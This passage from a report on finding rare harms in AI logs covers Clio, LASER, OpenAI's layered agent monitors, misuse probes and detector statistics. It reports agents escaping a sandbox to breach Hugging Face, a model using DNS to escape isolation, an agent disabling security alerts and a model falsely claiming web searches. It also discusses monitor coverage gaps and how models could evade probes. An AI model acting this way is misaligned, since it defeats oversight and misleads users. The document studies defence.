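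When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off both minimums and lets authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues still say Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", because it only identifies patterns across many conversations.

K-means clustering is designed to minimise the total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster centres. If every embedding has length 1, as is common, giving one strange record its own centre reduces this total by about 4 at most. Splitting a cluster of 1,000 ordinary records reduces it by 10 if the split lowers their average squared distance by just 0.01. The algorithm therefore tends to place its centres in large groups. Because it must assign every record to a cluster, the strange one ends up among records that it only partly resembles.

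Averaging concern ratings across a cluster hides a rare conversation with a high rating. If one conversation in a cluster of 400 is rated 5, the top rating, and the rest are rated 1, the average is 1.01. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters averaging below 1.75 off their comparison chart to make it easier to read. An otherwise harmless cluster reaches 1.75 only if nearly 19% of its conversations are rated 5.

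### Judging conversations before clustering them

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, reverses the order. Reasoning models first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then decide whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it, and then cluster the problems they find. Because each conversation gets a diagnosis and a severity score from 0 to 7, a company could read the most severe cases individually, including any that belong to no cluster.

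Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. That is a modest gain at the base rate of the million-record log. But the method found varied failures, such as repeated promises to finish work in the background, which ChatGPT could not do, and a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of a user's data.

It also found what may have been a romance scam, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The sender pleaded for money and described their distress, which the judging model counted as a sign that the user was upset. It might have missed a calmer message, and it would have missed the parent who received the wrong paracetamol dose, thanked the model and closed the chat.

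### LASER and repeated targeted search

OpenAI's LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, chooses what to review in a different way. OpenAI describes it as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". Searches that alternate between a cheap classifier and an expensive judge are a form of active learning, which usually goes like this:

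1. A reasoning model reviews a first batch of conversations and labels each one harmful or harmless.
2. A logistic classifier learns to predict the label from the conversation's embedding.
3. The classifier scores every conversation that nobody has reviewed.
4. The reasoning model reviews the highest-scoring ones, the new labels join the training data, and the search returns to step 2.

For an embedding e, the classifier's prediction is

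P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The calculation needs only one multiplication per number in the embedding, so scoring a million conversations is cheap compared with having a reasoning model read them.

Because the weights come from the harms found so far, they favour more harms of the same kind. If every harmful example is a scam, w points towards scams. A dangerous medical answer whose embedding has no component along w scores no higher than ordinary conversation, and the next round brings in more scams, which strengthen the same weights. Training a separate classifier for each kind of harm would keep one kind from dominating the search, but each classifier needs at least one example of its kind.

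The classifier also learns the reasoning model's mistakes. If the reasoning model labels an answer with a wrong dose as harmless, the classifier learns to give similar answers low scores, and later rounds are less likely to include them.

### A repeated scam and one dangerous answer

Suppose the million-record log contains 300 conversations in which 60 accounts ask for help with messages begging for gift cards. It also contains the single reply with a paracetamol dose ten times too high.

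Clio would probably put most of the scam conversations in one or two clusters with titles that reviewers would find suspicious. Reviewers would see these clusters even under the ordinary privacy rules, provided the clusters exceed both minimums. The paracetamol conversation would join perhaps 400 others about children's medicines. Its summary describes a parent asking about a dose but doesn't show that the answer was wrong, so a reviewer who saw the cluster would have no reason to open it.

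For the targeted search, suppose the first batch is a random sample of 10,000 conversations and each later round adds the 1,000 with the highest scores. The results for rounds 2 and 3 are invented, but plausible if the scam messages are very similar.

| Round | Reviewed | Scam conversations found | Chance of reviewing the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 10,000 | 3 | 1% |
| 2 (highest scores) | 1,000 | 150 | Close to 0 |
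| 3 (highest scores) | 1,000 | 100 | Close to 0 |
| Total | 12,000 | 253 | About 1% |

A random sample of 12,000 would contain about four of the scam conversations, so the targeted search finds roughly 70 times as many for the same number of reviews. The targeted search is slightly worse than random sampling at finding the conversation with the wrong dose, which a random sample would have a 1.2% chance of including. The classifier's training examples include a few harmless conversations about children's medicines and no harmful ones, so it ranks the whole topic low.

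Sampling can miss a smaller scam in the same way. If another 30 conversations in the log involved fake rental listings, the first round would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. Later rounds would probably miss them too, unless they resembled the gift-card messages. Reviewing a second random batch of 10,000 would raise the chance to 45%, which is a good reason to keep some random sampling in every round. The same batch would raise the chance of reviewing the wrong dose only from 1% to 2%.

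Clio could find both scams without a labelled example, although a group of 30 conversations might fall below the minimum cluster size. Once the company has one example, targeted search works better because it can also find individual conversations that the clustering put elsewhere. Neither method is likely to find the wrong dose. Finding it would require a detector that checks the content of every medical answer, such as one stage of a live monitor.

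### Counting after a targeted search

Of the 12,000 reviewed conversations, 253 (2.1%) are scams, about 70 times the true share in the log, which is 0.03%. The share of harmful conversations in each round rises from 0.03% to 15% and then falls to 10%, though the log itself does not change. Weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of selection can correct such estimates, but only if every record had some chance of being selected.

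The random first round gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, because finding three scam conversations in 10,000 is consistent with anywhere from about 60 to 880 in the whole log.

OpenAI has used much larger untargeted samples to estimate how often its models misbehave. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the deployment simulation mentioned earlier drew on about 1.3 million real conversations and had a new model rewrite the next reply in each. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. It also revealed a kind that nobody had listed, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and told users it had searched the web. Behaviour like this recurs across many conversations, whereas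 a one-in-a-million failure would appear about once in the whole sample.

Even a random sample describes only the log it comes from. OpenAI took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, generated new final replies with five recent models, graded them on 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with recent production data. It expected differences because people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and because chatbot use has changed since WildChat began.

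## Layered monitors for AI agents and misuse

Clio and LASER search complete logs. To stop an agent while it is working, a company needs a detector that keeps up with live traffic, but having a large language model read every record is expensive. AI companies therefore use layered monitors, in which a cheap detector screens all records and more expensive ones examine the records it flags. OpenAI has described a system that monitors its own agents, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems that detect misuse by customers. A record is one agent run in OpenAI's system and one prompt or exchange in the misuse systems.

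### One reviewer in March 2026

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in March 2026 used a single reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review the sessions of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff and pass suspicious ones to people. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the model reviewed sessions after they ended, examining both the tool calls and the agent's written reasoning. It looked for behaviour that did not fit the user's intent or broke internal security rules. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unreviewed.

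Over five months, the reviewer read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, and none led to an alert at the highest level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team could read. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most 50 runs per million led to a moderate alert. The counts alone don't give precision or recall, and the absence of top-level alerts is weak evidence that no run deserved one.

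Grading by severity probably did much to keep that number down. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the common problems each appeared in under 1% of traffic. In 20 million runs, one such problem could still occur almost 200,000 times.

Grades like these can depend on guesses about what an agent was trying to do. In one case, an automated job kept prompting an agent, which eventually replied with the kind of text attackers use to hijack a language model. Readers discussing the case under *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents* disagreed about why. One thought the agent hoped it was dealing with a less capable AI, and another thought it was more likely to be repeating examples from its training.

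### Four layers in October 2026

OpenAI later expanded the system. It paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks after failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, lists monitoring of whole runs among the changes the company made before restoring limited access. OpenAI expanded the system much further after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers of monitoring. The table follows the account in Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

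| Layer | Detector | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal states |
| 1 | Reviewer model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool calls |
| 2 | Investigating agent | The agent's full history, plus the results of any code the investigator runs |
| 3 | Automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs and other system records |

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The simplest probe is a logistic classifier like the one in the previous section, except that it reads the internal numbers at one token instead of a conversation's embedding. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed those numbers. If a model does 100 billion multiplications per token and has 80 layers that each produce 8,000 numbers, a probe that reads all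 80 layers adds 640,000 multiplications per token, less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's own work.

OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms. It is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to layer 1 because the probes are so sensitive. These are internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Presumably the probes would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little.

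The layer 1 reviewer gets the same context that the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It reviews traffic that skips the probes at certain points during a run, and OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI acknowledges that it had optimised the instructions for Sol.

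Layer 2 can find an innocent explanation that is missing from a short excerpt. An agent that attacks a server may be following the instructions of a security evaluation, so the investigator checks the evaluation's purpose and reconstructs the order of events. OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.

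OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an incident that could be relevant to both. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. It may have meant no harm, but disabling security alerts is dangerous whatever the reason.

Layer 3 runs only on sensitive workloads and decides whether to alert a person. It also uses evidence from outside the transcript, because an agent's account of a tool call may omit a connection that appears in the network log.

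For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, the system monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model can use tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

### False alarms and the people on call

The highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. But false alarms prevent the company from keeping notifications on around the clock for all traffic, Diario TI reports. Only frontier training has notifications at any hour. Most other traffic has them only during working hours, and they are off for internal Codex traffic. Axelsson described this problem in 2000, when he doubted that a security officer would keep checking alarms that were nearly always false.

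OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help when nobody is awake, but an unread false alarm would interrupt a training run, so the safeguard needs higher precision than an alert that only notifies people.

A version of the system monitors customers' use of tools with models that cross OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It can pause a conversation and send alerts to business customers, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. With little human review, customers bear more of the burden of false alarms.

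Internally, when a training sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the sample's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. It does this because earlier research found that if a model loses reward when its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI does track the number of flags from one training step to the next, and a change can lead it to modify or pause the run. Bridges and colleagues similarly advised comparing expected and actual numbers of alerts from network detectors.

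### The Hugging Face replay

In July 2026, OpenAI tested a research model's hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out, coordinated on an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports they reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says customer data was not affected.

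OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. When the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, it found that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

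The replay shows that the new monitors could find signs of trouble early in the recorded activity. It is a weak test of how they would handle the next incident, because OpenAI ran it after strengthening the monitors in response to this one, and nobody has published an independent check. An alert time also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged every run would have raised the alarm at once. OpenAI's description gives no numerical detection rates for its monitors.

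The incident was also easier to detect than a single bad run because many agents took part. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident independently and describes agents coming across the message board and joining an attack that lasted several days. A monitor that catches only one misbehaving run in 20 would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 such runs, if its misses were independent. One caught run is enough to reveal a coordinated attack, but the same monitor would miss 19 out of 20 agents that misbehaved alone.

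### The September DNS case

A case in September is better evidence because the monitors caught it live. A model in a training run used the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes the gap in isolation to a configuration error. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it improved their containment.

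The 18-minute response time is not typical of the whole system, because this was frontier training, the only kind of traffic that can alert someone at any hour. One success is also weak evidence of high recall, since OpenAI would not necessarily know about the escapes its monitors missed. OpenAI says it relies on three safeguards: training models to behave well, limiting what they can reach, and monitoring them. In September, the monitor detected an escape that the limits had failed to prevent.

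### Unreviewed traffic and less readable reasoning

In a three-week pilot on the system before its expansion, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found coverage gaps that may have caused about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for review to be missed between May and July. That is about a hundred times the share OpenAI had reported as unmonitored in March. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems. Such gaps lower recall however good the detectors are. If a monitor reviews only 90% of harmful runs and detects 90% of those, it catches 81% of all harmful runs.

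GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI's own tests (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*) and a British government review (reported by The Stack). Layers 1 and 2 both use that reasoning, so recall measured on an older model may overstate recall on Astra. Probes don't need readable text, and network logs don't depend on what the agent writes, so both are worth keeping in the system.

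### Misuse probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research papers, compares two detectors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described that month. Both look for users who want dangerous help, starting with probes and sending suspicious cases to a language model.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Text examined | The prompt and the answer | The prompt only |
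| Internal states examined | All layers of the network | One middle layer |
| Target | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Result against attackers | Strong performance in adversarial testing | Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method |

The last row doesn't show that Anthropic's detector is better. The digest describes cyberattacks as the harder subject, perhaps because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Either could ask for help finding the weakness in a piece of code, whereas questions about making a nerve agent have fewer innocent explanations.

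Anthropic's detector reads the answer as well as the prompt, which gives it more evidence, since an innocent-looking prompt can draw out a dangerous answer. Google's detector reads only the prompt, so it can act before the model has written anything. Neither would flag the wrong paracetamol dose, because the parent's question is harmless and Anthropic's detector checks the reply only for content about weapons.

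Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 exchanges per million, and needs about a fortieth of the computing power of its baseline, a classifier that reads every exchange in full. The refusal rate includes correct refusals, but because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate is probably close to it and at most very slightly higher. Each refusal inconveniences a user instead of taking up a reviewer's time, so 500 refusals may be more tolerable than 500 flags in a review queue.

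*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also found that pairing probes with a language model gave good accuracy with little compute. Google has added probes to Gemini. The paper reports that long inputs are particularly difficult for probes that work well on short ones.

Probes are likely to work less well on long records, because they score every token and those scores have to be combined into one for the record. If the scores are averaged, 20 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 100,000 barely change the result. If the maximum is used, every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token and independent errors, a 100-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false flag, and a 100,000-token prompt has a 9.5% chance. To keep the same false-alarm rate, a long agent run would therefore need a threshold much further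 into the tail than a short chat message.

Both detectors were built to catch misuse, so neither paper covers a model that learns during training to evade its own probes. OpenAI has to allow for that possibility because its monitors watch models in training.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a probe has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a reviewer model has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A record gets a final flag only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

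recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

These rates are illustrative and do not describe any company's system. For the million-record log with ten harmful records, they give the following averages.

| Stage | Harmful records left | Harmless records left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the probe | 9.5 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| After the reviewer | 8.55 | 500 | 1.7% |

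The reviewer alone would read all million records and flag 9 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Putting the probe in front cuts both the reading and the false flags by 95%, and it raises the expected number of missed harmful records by less than 0.5.

Even so, 98% of the final flags are false. A third layer with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would leave about 7.7 harmful records and 5 harmless ones, a precision of about 61%. Recall would fall to 77%, because each layer can only remove records from the flagged set.

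OpenAI's random 5% sample is an exception to that rule, because it sends the reviewer some of the harmful records that the probe missed. In this example, it would also send another 47,500 harmless records, nearly doubling the reviewer's workload, and raise overall recall only from 85.5% to 85.7%. If flags from the random sample joined the same queue, they would add 475 false alarms and halve the precision.

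The sample helps more when the probe fails badly. Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour triggers the probe in only 20% of cases. The two layers would catch 18% of it, or just under 22% with the random sample. Recall is still poor, but if the behaviour is common enough, the sample will eventually show that the probe is missing it.

Combined rates also depend on whether they are measured per check or per run. If a reviewer checks an agent 100 times during a run, and each check has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the run has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm.

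### When layers make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the layers' errors are independent. In general, the second factor has to come from the records that passed the first layer:

P(both flag) = P(probe flags) × P(reviewer flags, given that the probe flagged)

The reviewer's and probe's errors can be related differently on harmful and harmless records, with very different consequences. With individual recalls of 95% and 90%, the combined recall must lie between 85% and 90%, however the errors are related. The combined false-alarm rate can be anywhere from 0% to 1%. At the upper end, the probe also flags every harmless record that the reviewer flags, and the million-record log produces 10,000 false flags instead of 500.

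In a milder, more realistic case, 1% of harmless records are legitimate security work, such as testing a company's own servers. The probe flags 60% of these records and the reviewer flags 50%. Both flag other harmless records at lower rates, so their averages across all harmless records are still 5% and 1%.

| Harmless records | Share of log | Probe flags | Reviewer flags | Both flag, per million records in the log |
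|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 1% | 60% | 50% | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 99% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 220 |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1% | 3,220 |

The combined false-alarm rate is 0.32%, more than six times the product of the two layers' average rates. The errors in this example are independent within each row but dependent overall, because both layers raise more false alarms on the same kind of work. Clio found this pattern in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions about security.

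The layers in OpenAI's design could make the same mistakes for several reasons. The reviewer and the investigating agent are both language models that read the monitored agent's reasoning, so a misleading explanation could deceive both. If the same examples of misconduct shaped the probes and the reviewer's instructions, both could also miss a new kind of misconduct. The narrow bounds on recall don't rule out these shared mistakes, because they assume that the recalls of 95% and 90% apply to the harm in question. A layer adds most when it uses evidence that the earlier layers lacked, as OpenAI's layer 3 does with network logs.

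### Tuned thresholds instead of tail models

None of the three companies appears to have published a tail model for its detector's scores, meaning a distribution that predicts how many harmless runs should score above a given level. OpenAI describes a probe threshold tuned for high recall, followed by judgements from language models.

This is reasonable for the first layer, because a false-alarm rate of 5% is hardly in the tail. If the company has 100,000 harmless records that people have checked, about 5,000 will score above the right probe threshold, which is enough to set it accurately without assuming any shape for the distribution of scores.

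The false-alarm rate of the full sequence is also hard to measure directly. The probe and the reviewer would both flag about 50 of the 100,000 harmless records. After a third layer with a 1% false-alarm rate, an average of only 0.5 would remain, with a 61% chance that none would. The company could calculate the final rate as 5% × 1% × 1%, or 5 per million, but this assumes that the layers' errors are independent, much as SPOT assumes a generalized Pareto tail. Both methods estimate rates that the data are too sparse to show directly, and both estimates can be wrong by a large factor.

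Multilevel splitting, described in the section on rare outputs, also multiplies a series of larger probabilities, but it estimates each one only from the cases that passed the previous level. A company can do the same with its monitors by running the first two layers on a million recent records, having people check the 500 or so that both flag, and measuring the third layer's false alarm rate on the harmless ones. It would then have about five false alarms to count instead of half of one, and it would not have to assume that the layers fail independently.

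## Measuring detectors when harmful records are rare

A detector's usefulness depends on how common harmful records are. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If one record in 100 is harmful, about 90% of its flags are correct. If one in 100,000 is harmful, as in the million-record log, only 0.9% are correct. The ROC curve doesn't show this difference because it plots only recall against the false-alarm rate, which are the same in both logs.

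The table also includes a test set in which half the records are harmful. F1 is the F-measure from the server-log studies. The last row shows the largest share of the harmful records that reviewers could find if they can read 1,000 records per million.

| Measure | Half harmful | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.9% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
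| F1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Highest possible recall with 1,000 reviews per million | 0.2% | 10% | 100% |

As harmful records become rarer, a detector's precision falls but its accuracy rises, because accuracy mostly counts harmless records that the detector correctly ignored. F1 falls with precision, but it gives precision and recall equal weight. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.64, and so does one with 50% precision and 90% recall. A company looking for catastrophic outputs would much prefer the second, because it catches 90% of them.

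Recall at a fixed review budget is closer to what a company needs to know. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's offline monitor flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000 in August 2026, but only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. For harm that only a person can confirm, the relevant recall is the share of harmful records that get into those 50. This share depends on traffic as well as the detector, so it will usually fall if traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same. A harmful record that narrowly misses the queue lowers it as much as one the detector ranks last.

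The area under the ROC curve summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful record scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose detector A ranks nine of the log's ten harmful records above every harmless record, and the tenth in the middle. Detector B ranks all ten just below the top 5% of harmless records. Both have an ROC area of 0.95, but reviewing the 1,000 highest-scoring records would catch nine harmful records with A and none with B.

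### ROC or precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under it is about 0.9 for detector A and 0.0001 for detector B. The arguments for using precision-recall curves whenever one class is rare are weaker than people often assume, though examples like this have persuaded many researchers that these curves are the right choice.

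In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved that a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information on a fixed dataset. If one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and the reverse also holds. When the detectors' curves cross, the one with the larger area under its ROC curve can have the smaller area under its precision-recall curve.

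They also showed that joining the points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines is wrong. Suppose a strict threshold gives one true flag and no false ones, and a looser threshold gives nine true flags and 1,000 false ones. Halfway between them are five true flags and 500 false ones, a precision of 1%. A straight line would give a precision of 50% there, and an area under the curve between the two thresholds of 0.40 instead of 0.012. *Precrec*, which describes a program for drawing both curves, warns that other programs neglect several details of how the curves relate.

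*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that ROC plots of imbalanced data can look deceptively good because viewers misinterpret the false-alarm rate. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, and a rate of 9 in a million is about a thousandth of a millimetre from it. Nobody could see the difference, but in the million-record log the first rate gives a precision of 0.9% and the second gives 50%. This is a good reason to plot precision, but it does not prove that the area under a precision-recall curve is the better number for choosing between detectors.

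McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that in general it isn't. They express both areas as averages over thresholds set at the scores of the harmful records:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-alarm rate / flag rate)

The flag rate is the share of all records that score above the threshold. Dividing by it gives much more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the flag rate is low.

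Suppose a detector ranks a harmless record first and a harmful one second. Swapping them raises the precision at the harmful record from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.05 to the precision-recall area if there are ten harmful records. Moving the tenth harmful record from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000 adds only 0.000001. The ROC area rises by 0.0000001 in both cases. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, precision-recall area gives more weight to corrections at high scores, while ROC area weights all corrections equally.

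The choice between ROC area and precision-recall area depends on the consequences of mistakes. If reviewers have little time, a harmless record at the top of the queue wastes it, so the extra weight that precision-recall area gives to high-scoring records makes sense. If a missed record could be a catastrophe, McDermott and colleagues think a measure should reward corrections to harmful records with low scores, however rare harm is. With no particular use in mind, they see no reason to value one correction above another, which favours ROC area. They also used a language model to help review 1.5 million papers and found that authors often claim precision-recall area is better without a citation, or cite papers that do not argue for it.

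Their last theorem is the most worrying for chat logs. Suppose a log mixes two groups of records, and harm is much rarer in one of them. If the detector's scores for the rarer group are well calibrated and its base rate is low enough, the single correction that most improves precision-recall area will be in the other group. One simulation used base rates of 5% and 1%. The researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly, keeping the best of 15 shuffles each time. Choosing by precision-recall area worsened the ranking within the 1% group, while choosing by ROC area improved the ranking within both groups. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates but showed the predicted bias where the rates differed more.

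In a deployment log, the two groups might be marketing chats, where scams are fairly common, and medical chats, where dangerous answers are very rare. A company that chose its detector by the area under the precision-recall curve could get better at finding scams but worse at finding dangerous medical answers. Measuring the detector separately on each kind of harm avoids this, if there are enough examples of each.

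### Recomputing precision

Researchers often build test sets in which about half the records are harmful, because they need enough harmful examples to measure recall. Converting the precision on such a set to the mixture in real use is easiest with odds:

true flags : false flags = (harmful : harmless) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

For the detector at the start of this section, recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 900. It raises about nine true flags for every false one when there are 99 harmless records for each harmful one, but about 111 false flags for every true one when there are 99,999.

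The same rule works when a paper reports only precision and the share of harmful records in its test set. Suppose a detector has 99% precision on a test set where half the records are harmful, or 99 true flags for every false one. The million-record log has about 100,000 harmless records for each harmful one, so the odds that a flag is true fall by a factor of 100,000 and precision falls to 0.1%.

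Balanced sets also tend to be too small for this conversion. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 harmless records, its measured precision is 100%, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 false flags in the million-record log. Showing that the rate is below 9 in a million would take about 333,000 harmless records with no false alarms. Those records would also have to resemble real traffic, including the security work and strange formatting that detectors tend to flag by mistake.

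### When a search finds nothing

The conversion needs a base rate, which a company can rarely measure directly. Reviewers label almost only the records that the detector flags, so the harmful records it misses look the same in the data as harmless ones.

Suppose someone has checked N independent records and found no harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

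(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, if a search of N records finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful records is about 3/N. For a million records, that is 3 per million. If the search used a detector with recall r, it would have found only a share r of the harmful records, so the bound becomes 3/(rN). With a recall of 50%, that is 6 per million. For a kind of harm that the detector never catches, r is 0 and the search gives no upper bound.

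*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports a search that identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models had reached the open internet. If the same scan had looked for another kind of incident and found none, the formula would bound that incident's rate at about 6 per billion transcripts with perfect recall and 12 per billion with 50% recall.

Those figures depend on the records being independent, but incidents tend to come in groups. The same outside partner built all four evaluations that Anthropic identified. If one mistake in an evaluation affects thousands of transcripts, the number of evaluations matters more than the number of transcripts, and the bound is much weaker.

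### Auditing what the detector passed

To find out what a detector misses, a company can review a random sample of the records it did not flag. OpenAI does this with 5% of the traffic that its probes pass. If the detector missed ten harmful records, the chance that a 5% sample contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The detector would have to miss about 59 harmful records for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

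Each miss in the sample represents 20 misses in the log, so the estimates vary widely from sample to sample. If the detector caught nine harmful records and missed ten, its true recall is 47%.

| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 20 | 31% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 40 or more | 18% or less |

No possible audit result would give the correct number of misses. If the company found one miss, it could say with 95% confidence only that the total was between 1 and about 110. If the person or model doing the audit recognises just 90% of the harm it reads, the chance of finding nothing rises from 60% to 63%, and each miss found represents about 22 misses.

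### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the offline monitoring of the company's internal AI use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reproduces the sampling rates. The monitors read every response with extended reasoning from common agent tools, but only a sample of other traffic, including one category at 0.2%. The next table applies the audit arithmetic to four of the rates, assuming that each harmful record is sampled independently and that the monitor recognises every harmful record it reads.

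| Internal traffic | Share read | Chance of missing all of 10 harmful records | Harmful records needed for a 95% chance of reading one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 6% | 11 |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 60% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 98% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 99.8% | About 15,000 |

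If only 0.2% of harmful records are found, each one found represents 500. A company that found none in a month of this traffic could not rule out that it contained a thousand harmful records.

The sampling rates understate coverage of agent runs. An agent sends its model many requests, and each usually includes the earlier steps of the run, so one sampled request can reveal much of what happened before it. This probably explains why, according to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent tools reaches the monitor that samples 25% of calls. If a run has 100 requests and each has a 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one of them, and the chance is much lower for a short run.

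ai.rud.is also claims that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in the 0.2% category. It gives no evidence for this, and it attributes the higher rating mainly to a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sound like internal Anthropic traffic. A different set of incidents shows what such a rate would mean. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic noticed only in a later review. If each incident was a single run, a random 0.2% of the 141,006 runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the three.

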